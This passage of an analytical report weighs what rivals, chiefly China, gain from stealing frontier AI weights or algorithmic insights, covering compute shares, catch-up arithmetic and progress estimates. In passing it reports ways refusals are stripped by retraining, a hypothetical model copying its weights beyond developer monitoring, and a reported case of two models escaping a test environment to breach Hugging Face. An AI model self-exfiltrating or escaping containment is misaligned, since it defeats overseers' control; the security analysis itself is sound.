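The argument about security is better, but it depends on the size of the model file. A researcher who commented on the scenario before its publication expected China to steal at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's post-training, and probably the full weights too. He said that developers were getting more of their gains from post-training smaller models and that compression was improving, so limits on uploads would protect less than the scenario assumed. He also noted that OpenBrain makes only three main models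 before its security becomes very strong in December 2027, so two thefts would already take two of the three. He still thought it possible that there would be only one theft. If he is right, the United States would still run more copies and experiments, but China would have the same model for much of 2027.

### How much compute each side has

The scenario's figure for China's compute has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier dataset of more than 500 systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75% and 15%. The two measure different things, so the lower figure for China does not prove that its share has fallen.

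Both figures are uncertain, mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if the customs-based 10% left out all of these chips, adding them would raise China's share only to about 15%. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so Chinese developers can use more compute than China holds. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit such rentals and that its smuggling estimate does not count them.

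The United States has five to seven times as much compute as China, but s in the catch-up model compares the thief's project with the leader's, not one country with another. For the scenario's pooled Chinese effort, s is a half. In reality, Chinese companies were still releasing rival models in the second half of 2026, with no sign of a merger. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put together. For a single company of that size, s is well below a tenth. A stolen model would be worth much more to the Chinese government if it could first persuade or force the country's companies to share their chips.

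Chip controls affect s directly. China cannot legally buy the best American chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Each Huawei processor is also weaker, so Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

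Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its present capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimated stock of smuggled chips is about eight times Horinger's capacity, so border enforcement currently matters more to China's compute than any one domestic site. Smuggling alone will probably not close the gap with the United States, though, because that would take millions of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

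Legal chip sales could add much more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI found that the compute in AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country buying 10% of new compute would see its share fall to 4% within a year if it kept buying the same amount.

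### Can developers with less compute keep up?

Once the leader replaces the stolen model, the thief is in the same position as any developer with less compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether such a developer can make up for a tenfold disadvantage by using its chips more efficiently. Under the essay's test, a better method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the gap at tenfold.

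The follower could invent better methods. Scarce compute encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has developed several techniques that save compute. The follower may also be more willing to gamble on an unusual design, since a failed training run costs a large company much more. But the leaders can test more ideas, and some inventions help most in large training runs. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the major advances in language models have come from companies with a lot of compute, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to innovate faster.

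Copying the leader's methods is more promising and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute to train its reasoning model R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But the leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes its weights. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working in the meantime.

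Followers can also train on the outputs of stronger models, the one route that clearly favours them. Epoch AI guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, but it does not rule out that they could, and it describes the evidence as limited. This conclusion fits the current lag well, since a follower that makes up most, but not all, of its disadvantage by copying would stay some months behind indefinitely.

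The essay predicts that the gap between the United States and China will narrow little over the next two or three years. It also predicts that leading companies will gain more from running large numbers of AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. The same effect raised *a* in the example above.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States' lead could become much longer, reaching 12 to 24 months by 2028, if Washington stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to data centres abroad and prevents Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. Otherwise, Chinese developers could be only a few months behind, or level. Anthropic has an interest in these restrictions because it competes with the Chinese companies whose supplies they would limit, and those companies' cheap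 models threaten its sales.

Anthropic's central argument is that more compute leads to better algorithms as well as bigger models. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to more discoveries, and AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to become a lasting advantage in AI. It cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

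In the catch-up model, with an 11-fold gap and six months per generation, a follower working alone would finish the next generation 12 to 24 months after the leader if a were between about 0.46 and 0.67. These values are reasonable, so Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is possible. But the calculation assumes that followers learn nothing from leaders. Anthropic's proposals would stop some of that learning, but Chinese researchers would still read papers, hire people from American companies and study how new products behave.

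Some of Anthropic's evidence also comes from people who gain from describing the chip controls as harmful. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge", but Chinese executives want the controls lifted. The estimates of Huawei's output are firmer, because Anthropic's source puts it at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, close to Epoch AI's independent figure. The claim that China is short of compute is therefore much better supported than the claim that the shortage could give the United States a lead of a year or two.

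### When one model is enough

If a stolen model can already do what the thief wants, it doesn't matter how long the thief would need to build the next one. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The company released it only to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

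An attacker needs little compute to run network attacks with an AI model. One simulated attack with an earlier model cost UK AISI about $85, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. A state with a fiftieth of the leader's compute could easily afford that, and so could many criminal groups. Newer models may cost more to run, but attacks would still cost far less than AI research.

Compute still affects how much damage an attacker can do. Defenders with more chips can run more copies of the model to search their own systems, and if they start first, they can fix many weaknesses before the thief finds them. A stolen cyber model is therefore most dangerous soon after the leader finishes it, when the thief may know of weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

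Such a defence would be harder against biological weapons. In *AI 2027*, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of Agent-3, can give amateurs detailed help in designing a bioweapon. OpenBrain can refuse dangerous requests as long as the model stays on its own servers, but a thief could remove those safeguards. The US government in the story fears that terrorists with the weights might destroy civilisation. Such a group would not need to match OpenBrain's research or its next model, so even a two-year lead in compute would not protect anyone from it.

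## What a thief gains from the weights alone

The thief in the catch-up model had the leader's weights and methods, and staff as good as the leader's. A thief that gets only the weights is worse off, because they contain much less than the leader knows.

### What is in the file and what is not

Training the most powerful models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes that a thief could acquire many of the same capabilities without paying for any of it. Sella Nevo's team at RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says weights need special protection because they combine the results of compute, processed data and better algorithms, and because a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief would still need chips, software and skill, so this isn't always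 possible.

The thief gets a working copy that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw, the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and a starting point for further training.

A thief who runs a copy of the weights avoids the programs that screen requests and log misuse, because those run on the developer's servers. The copy will still refuse certain requests, because the developer trained the model to do so, but Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users can disable such refusals by retraining a model on harmful examples. They report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later, although it may also weaken useful abilities. To undo it, a thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

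The weights are the end product of training, and a thief cannot work out from them the order of the training stages, the settings, the practice tasks or the failed experiments that taught the developer's staff what to avoid. It therefore cannot repeat the training run. To match the developer's next model, the thief has to steal again or rely on its own research.

### The motives for stealing weights

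Dave Banerjee lists the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, and doubts most of them.

He expects that a thief would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, lacks the data centres to run a model as cheaply as OpenAI does. If the stolen model was unreleased and better value than anything on sale, he assumes that the owner would release its best model and undercut the thief. The owner could also prove that the model was its own by training it in advance to react to a secret phrase, then typing the phrase into the suspicious service.

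By contrast, *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence against such theft, claims that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the original provider's advantage. The cost is not negligible, because every answer uses chips. But the thief has no training costs to recover, so with data centres as good as the developer's it could charge less and still make money. Banerjee's view therefore fits Russia better than it fits a large Chinese company, which has more chips and a home market closed to American services. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* expects Chinese developers to use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones and sell those. The secret phrase would probably not work on these smaller models.

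Criminals have easier ways to get cheap access to AI models than stealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accounts, so the victims pay for the computing. It also reports that a reseller offered Z.ai's GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. Anyone selling access to a stolen model on the same forums would have to compete with those prices.

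Banerjee thinks the weights give a thief little research insight beyond the architecture. A reader replied that the architecture could itself be informative and that a thief might work out some of the training data. The reader has a point, since an unusual architecture is an algorithmic insight and would save the thief the experiments that led to it. But a spy who wants methods would do better to steal documents and code. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to take the weights has probably already taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

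Misuse is a stronger motive. Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance, weapons development and bioterrorism, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressure that restrains a company. How much the thief gains depends on what it could do without the theft. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A model is worth stealing for misuse only if it can do something dangerous that these models cannot.

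A thief could also sell the weights to another government. Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights are worth much if free models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. With a four-month lead, $100 million works out to $25 million per month of advantage. What the developer spent is a poor guide to the price, because a buyer pays only for what it can do before a free equivalent appears. The buyer also cannot tell how many other copies the thief has sold.

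Activists who believe that AI should be open to everyone might publish the weights. Banerjee considers this very unlikely and expects governments to avoid it, because being known to have stolen from an American company would damage their diplomatic relations. He is probably right about governments, although the secret phrase would show whose model it was but not who took it. Outside activists would need to be very skilled hackers, but an employee with the same beliefs would already be inside the company. Publishing the weights would level the race more than any other use of a stolen model, because every rival with enough chips would immediately catch up with that model and nobody could undo the release.

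Banerjee's list of thieves includes a model with goals of its own, which might copy its weights to computers that its developer does not monitor. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they reached internal data sets and company credentials. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* mentions no attempt by either model to copy itself, but it does show that models can escape from environments meant to contain them.

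### Why an unreleased model is worth more

The motive Banerjee takes most seriously, at least for a state in the race, is early access to an unreleased model. He imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 internally to make its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by as much, which he thinks would make it dramatically easier to leapfrog the leader. He is less sure the model would be worth stealing if it did not speed up research.

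His example depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of anything free to download, and on how much it speeds up research. A simple formula combines the two:

extra research = D × (m − 1)

Here D is the number of months before a free model matches the stolen one, and m is how many times faster the thief's research goes with the stolen model than with its existing tools. The result is in months of the thief's ordinary work.

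| Stolen model | D | m | Extra research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, four months ahead of free models | 4 | 2 | 4 months |
| Unreleased, no help to research | 6 | 1 | none |
| Unreleased, fivefold speed-up, thief has the leader's compute | 6 | 5 | 24 months |
| Unreleased, fivefold speed-up, thief has a fifth of the leader's compute | 6 | 2.2 | about 7 months |

The numbers are illustrative. The doubling in the top row comes from the earlier rough estimate for an eight-point gap on Epoch AI's index, and that estimate was probably too high. The six months for the unreleased model include two months in which the developer keeps it in-house and four in which open-weight developers catch up.

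The bottom row uses the earlier square-root rule for labour and experiments. For the leader to work five times as fast with the same experiments, the model must do 25 times the work of its human staff. A thief with a fifth of the chips can run a fifth of the copies, which do five times the work of its human staff and give a speed-up of √5, or about 2.2. The speed-up may be smaller in practice. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total.

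The four months in the top row are also an upper limit because anyone who can open an account can use a released model for research without stealing it. The thief therefore gains mainly secrecy and freedom from safeguards.

By contrast, the fivefold model could give the thief up to two years of extra research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, and the fivefold model is the only case in the table that fits this warning. Stealing a released model cannot erase years of advantage while free models are only months behind.

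Leapfrogging is harder than Banerjee suggests, because the owner has the model too. In six months with the model, the owner does work that would ordinarily take it 30 months. A thief with equal compute and equally good methods does the same, so it stops falling further behind but does not get ahead. A thief with a fifth of the compute does only about 13 months of work at its own ordinary pace, and the gap keeps growing. The thief could still overtake the owner if the owner stopped using the model, perhaps out of concern for safety.

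The second row shows no gain because the formula counts only research. A model that doesn't help AI researchers can still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities, so Banerjee's doubt about such models applies to the race but not to espionage or war. The Cipher Brief predicts that China will use stolen internal models for military and cyber purposes. It also points out that hackers could know more about a company's unreleased models than American security officials, who may never have seen them. In that case, the government could not warn the likely targets.

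### Weights without the code

A file of weights can't be used without a program that loads it and performs the right calculations in the right order. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* is an online forum question about whether a thief could work out that program for an unreleased model with no public information.

One reply points out that the file at least lists the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make it up, with their sizes and probably with useful names. Some files also contain details of the architecture. A thief could tell from the names and sizes how many layers the model has and how large they are, but might still have to guess the activation functions, the simple formulas that transform the numbers passing through each layer.

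Another reply in the thread estimates that the rest of the job would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new elements the design has. That range is too wide to be much use, but the example behind it helps. Programmers had to do a fair amount of work to get Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, running properly, even though they started with a paper describing it and a faulty program.

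The thief can test its guesses about the program that runs the model, because a badly wrong program produces gibberish. Small errors are harder to find because they only make the model somewhat worse, and a thief that has never used the original may not notice.

Few thieves would end up with only the weights. The forum reply adds that whoever can take the weights can very likely take part of the code too, and the architecture is then not hard to work out. The computers that run a model need both the weights and the code. A thief is more likely to lack the additional software that lets a model use tools or carry out long tasks. Without it, the stolen copy could do worse than the developer's product until the thief wrote a replacement.

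### A model that holds its developer's secrets

Banerjee thinks weights reveal few methods, except that if OpenAI trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief could question the model about them. The reader who challenged him on architecture also doubted this exception, because today's frontier models do not tell users how their developers trained them and the information is probably not in their training data.

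That objection is strong for models built for sale but weaker for models that a company builds to help its own researchers, because internal documents would be natural training material for the latter. A thief would also have an advantage over a paying customer, since it could remove the refusals and ask unlimited questions unnoticed. The thief would still have to check the answers by experiment, because language models present invented details as fact. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the model confidential documents only when a task requires them, rather than training on them, which keeps their contents out of the weights.

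Banerjee mentions online learning as another exception. A model that learns online keeps updating its weights after training, while people use it. Suppose thousands of copies of such a model spent a year working with a company's researchers, and the company merged what they had learned into one set of weights. Those weights could hold practical experience that nobody had written down, and stealing them would be closer to hiring the company's staff than to copying a finished product. The stolen copy would become outdated quickly, though, because it would learn only from the thief's work while the original kept learning from the company's.

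### An attacker who needs only a few answers

A criminal group needs little computing power to do harm and can easily rent it. Help Net Security notes that criminals already run open-weight models on rented servers, where no provider checks their requests or bans their accounts. They could run a stolen model the same way.

Getting the weights is the hard part for a gang or a terrorist group. A company that can withstand ordinary cybercriminals would probably keep such a group out, so the group would more likely get a copy that somebody else has stolen and then sold, lost or published. A state that steals a dangerous model and guards it badly could therefore arm people who could not have stolen it themselves.

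Even then, the advantage may be short. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, so a criminal who waits that long can usually download an equally capable model. The advantage would last longer if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if the stolen model had been trained on dangerous biological material that open-weight developers left out of their training data.

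A state, too, may want only a few answers. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, although American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema describes the worry that foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Such a service would need to find a code-breaking method only once. If a stolen model could do that in a single long run, it would not matter that the owner had a better model six months later. But if the developer had already found the method, a spy would do better to steal the notes describing it, which are much smaller than the weights.

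### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of RAND's five security levels. According to ProtoThema, companies at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment.

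SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission after getting in through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. A source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity purposes, and Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. The model still ran under Anthropic's control, but if the group had taken the weights, it could have kept using the model indefinitely.

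News of a break-in can take a long time to come out. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), intruders entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the public, and the press reported the breach only the following year. A theft of weights in 2026 could stay hidden in the same way, or the victim might not know of it, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The public record is better evidence that nobody has openly sold or published a stolen frontier model than that nobody has stolen one, since a developer would have a good chance of recognising its own model.

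## How much algorithmic insights contribute to progress

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some algorithmic insights more valuable than any single model, because a thief that takes a developer's methods can use them in every model it trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. They add that a stolen training recipe is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. For a rival that has these resources, the value of an insight depends on how much compute it saves.

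### How an insight acts like extra compute

Suppose a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the compute. With the same compute as before, the developer can now train a model that would previously have needed three times as much. Its *effective compute*, which is its actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, has tripled.

RAND's examples include the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Older designs such as the LSTM read a passage one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before it. The transformer relates all the words to one another at once, so many chips can share the work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the two designs, trained at several sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that at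 10¹⁵ operations the transformer needed about 6 times less compute to predict text equally well. At 30 times that scale it needed 26 times less, so an insight like this is worth more to a developer with more compute.

Another of RAND's examples is a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little data. Developers that trained smaller models on more data got better models from the same chips.

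*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla rule. The paper describes long periods of small refinements between rare large advances. A spy who steals a year's worth of methods might therefore get very little, or might get an advance as large as the transformer.

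Some insights improve a model after its main training. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival that learned the technique before its inventors published it. The rival would not have gained a model, but it could have made all its own later models much more useful. Other insights reduce the computing power needed to run finished models, which would help a thief with few chips run more copies.

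### How much methods improve each year

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5x to 2x a year.

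*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two others. Dario Amodei guessed about 4x a year in 2025, and a study of the falling price of running open models found about 3x. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is an executive's guess and the price study measures the cost of using models.

A later estimate is twice as high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, then separated the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI, where most of them work, summarises the result as the training compute needed for the same capability falling about sixfold each year. Estimates range from 2x to 50x across model families, and two other methods gave 10x and 20x.

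The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the post lists the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16x a year for the median level, and 60x a year in an average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels mattered most. The author expects a fall of about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

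Much of the difference arises because the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the later ones use benchmarks and so also include some of the gains from post-training. Post-training now takes a large share of compute.

MIRI's 16x to 60x range is also a poor guide to how fast frontier developers' methods improve, because it measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that a bigger model has often reached before. Such a developer can train on the bigger model's outputs, which the leader could not do. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute.

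Small changes in the data can also change the results enormously. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would mean an implausible 244-million-fold improvement. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author conceded that inefficient models such as Grok were a weakness of the method but said that levels without them still showed gains of 16x to 26x. A commenter still thought the figure too high for catch-up progress.

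The statistical models behind the lower estimates assume that every developer has equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI's essay, correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and says that his guess might change from day to day.

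He also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs are not very different. Much of the improvement probably comes from better data and from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get bigger. A spy who copied the methods but not the cleaned and specialised data would therefore miss part of the gain, which makes theft less valuable.

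### Trading insights for compute

If methods improve r-fold each year and one developer keeps its new methods to itself for t years, they are worth rᵗ times its compute. To offset a compute gap of G, it needs

t = ln G / ln r years.

For a fivefold gap and 3x progress per year, t is ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years. The table shows how many months of exclusive insights would offset gaps of different sizes.

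| Compute gap | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 10x | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 16x | 30 months | 19 months | 12 months |
| 100x | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months |

The 16x row matches ChinaTalk's estimate of the difference between the top American and Chinese labs. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a Chinese lab would need methods two and a half years ahead of its American rivals' to make up for it.

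Stealing a leader's methods cannot give the thief better methods than the leader, because the leader still has them. Suppose a leader has five times the thief's compute and is 11 months ahead in methods that improve 6x a year. The lead in methods is also worth a factor of about five, so the leader has about 25 times the thief's effective compute. Stealing all the methods would help the thief as much as a fivefold increase in chips, but the leader would still have five times as much effective compute. To close that gap, the thief would need another 11 months' worth of insights that the leader does not know.

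The compute gap that insights would have to offset is also changing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If these trends continue, both companies pay similar prices for compute, and methods improve 3x a year, OpenAI would need about three more months of exclusive insights each year to offset Anthropic's faster growth.

The table probably overstates how much a thief with few chips would gain, because it assumes that an insight helps everyone equally. In the transformer experiment, the saving grew fourfold while compute grew 30-fold. If that pattern held, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would get less than half the leader's gain from the same idea. The exact share is very uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, tens of millions of times less than a frontier training run.

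### What separates the best models

Another way to weigh insights is to compare developers directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then estimated this regression:

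log-odds of a right answer = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder belongs to the individual model. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79 (β), and models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than equally large models from the first. Shared progress over roughly a year and a half was therefore worth about 7.5 times as much compute (0.69/0.79 ≈ 0.88, and 10^0.88 ≈ 7.5). That is about 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 estimate. Oddly, the whole gain appears between the first and second of the three periods, so the regression does not show steady progress.

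At the frontier, the three economists attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model from the first period in their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best from the last. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, which added 2.9 points on the log-odds scale. Shared progress added 0.7 points and the developer effect added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 points because it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. The economists conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

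Methods matter much more away from the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient of them, each used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. This advantage includes gains from good data and stronger "teacher" models, so some of it doesn't come from better algorithms.

The comparison cannot measure the value of an insight that every developer already has. All the major developers in the sample used transformers, and the Chinchilla rule was public before the sample began. Because the regression includes no developers without these insights, their value is absorbed into the constant or β. A developer that had missed the transformer would have fallen far behind however much compute it had. A finding that compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences at the frontier therefore does not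 mean that insights account for only 10 to 20% of progress.

The developer effect matters more for a race because it measures what rivals lacked. By the study's formula, OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic about nine times, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero for each of the three.

The study probably also overstates compute's share. It starts from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Starting from GPT-4 would have made the growth in compute much smaller. The figure for GPT-4.5's training, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate and is roughly sixty times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the later GPT-5. The researchers still found compute to be the main driver when they repeated the analysis without such estimates. They left out reasoning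 models, the main advance in methods at the end of the period studied, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

Other analysts attribute more of the progress to methods. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that better software accounts for half of recent progress. RAND's figures, with compute growing fivefold and methods improving threefold each year, imply about 40% (log 3 / log 15). If methods improved sixfold a year, the share would be just over half. The regression's figure is lower mostly because of the 5,000-fold growth between the two models it compares.

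### What it costs to find an insight

If a rival could find the leader's insights on its own with few resources, it would have less reason to steal them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute that the original researchers used in their published experiments. Google's team trained the first transformers on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently.

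Barnett then calculated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100 chips. A limit equal to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half. He concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The compute needed is rising, and if his trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which is still little more than 1% of the chips in Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

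Like the regression, the list has limits. Barnett could count only published insights, so his results do not cover what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind keep secret. For each idea, he counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced it, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at full scale. He also gave every innovation equal weight, from the transformer to a small change in how a network scales its numbers, so half the innovations could account for far less than half the progress.

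Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes instead that restricting a rival's chips would make the most valuable algorithmic ideas harder to find and test. He estimates that ideas that help only at large scale account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. His team tested several published improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any size together gave about a 3.5-fold saving. Another, which reduces the memory a model needs, brought no benefit at that size, although developers of large models now rely on it. Because these experiments were small, he based the 99% mainly on published results.

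Having an idea takes less compute than proving that it works in a frontier model. An Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer with little compute can come up with such ideas but cannot test which ones work at large scale. A stolen list of the methods the leader uses and those it abandoned would save the rival those experiments, so the rival would gain more from the list than from the same ideas in published papers.

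### How insights spread without theft

Researchers publish many algorithmic insights, which rivals can then use freely. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed only five. He suspects that even this overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work. Leading American companies now publish much less, but Chinese developers still describe many of their methods.

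Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, and notes that others move from poorer labs and universities to the richest companies. Gossip spreads ideas too. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck reports that researchers at AI companies sometimes tell him things that sound like important leaks, and that some companies keep good track of rumours about their competitors.

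Rivals may also rediscover a method once they know that it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. A product can reveal that a method exists without revealing its details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders could easily notice that OpenAI's models had begun to reason before answering, whereas a subtle training trick leaves no visible sign. Small tricks may therefore stay secret longer than big ideas.

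Some insights stay exclusive much longer than others. The transformer was never secret. Buck says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, but he doesn't say how long before. OpenAI had its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before the release of o1 showed the public that it worked. DeepSeek matched o1 four months after that, so OpenAI had the method to itself for up to 14 months.

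If every insight stayed exclusive for 14 months, the leader's methods would always be equivalent to having about 3.6 times as much compute with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, or 8 times as much with progress of 6x a year. If insights stayed exclusive for only four months, the advantage would be 1.4x or 1.8x. The four-month case is probably closer to normal, since companies now release models sooner after training them than OpenAI did with o1.

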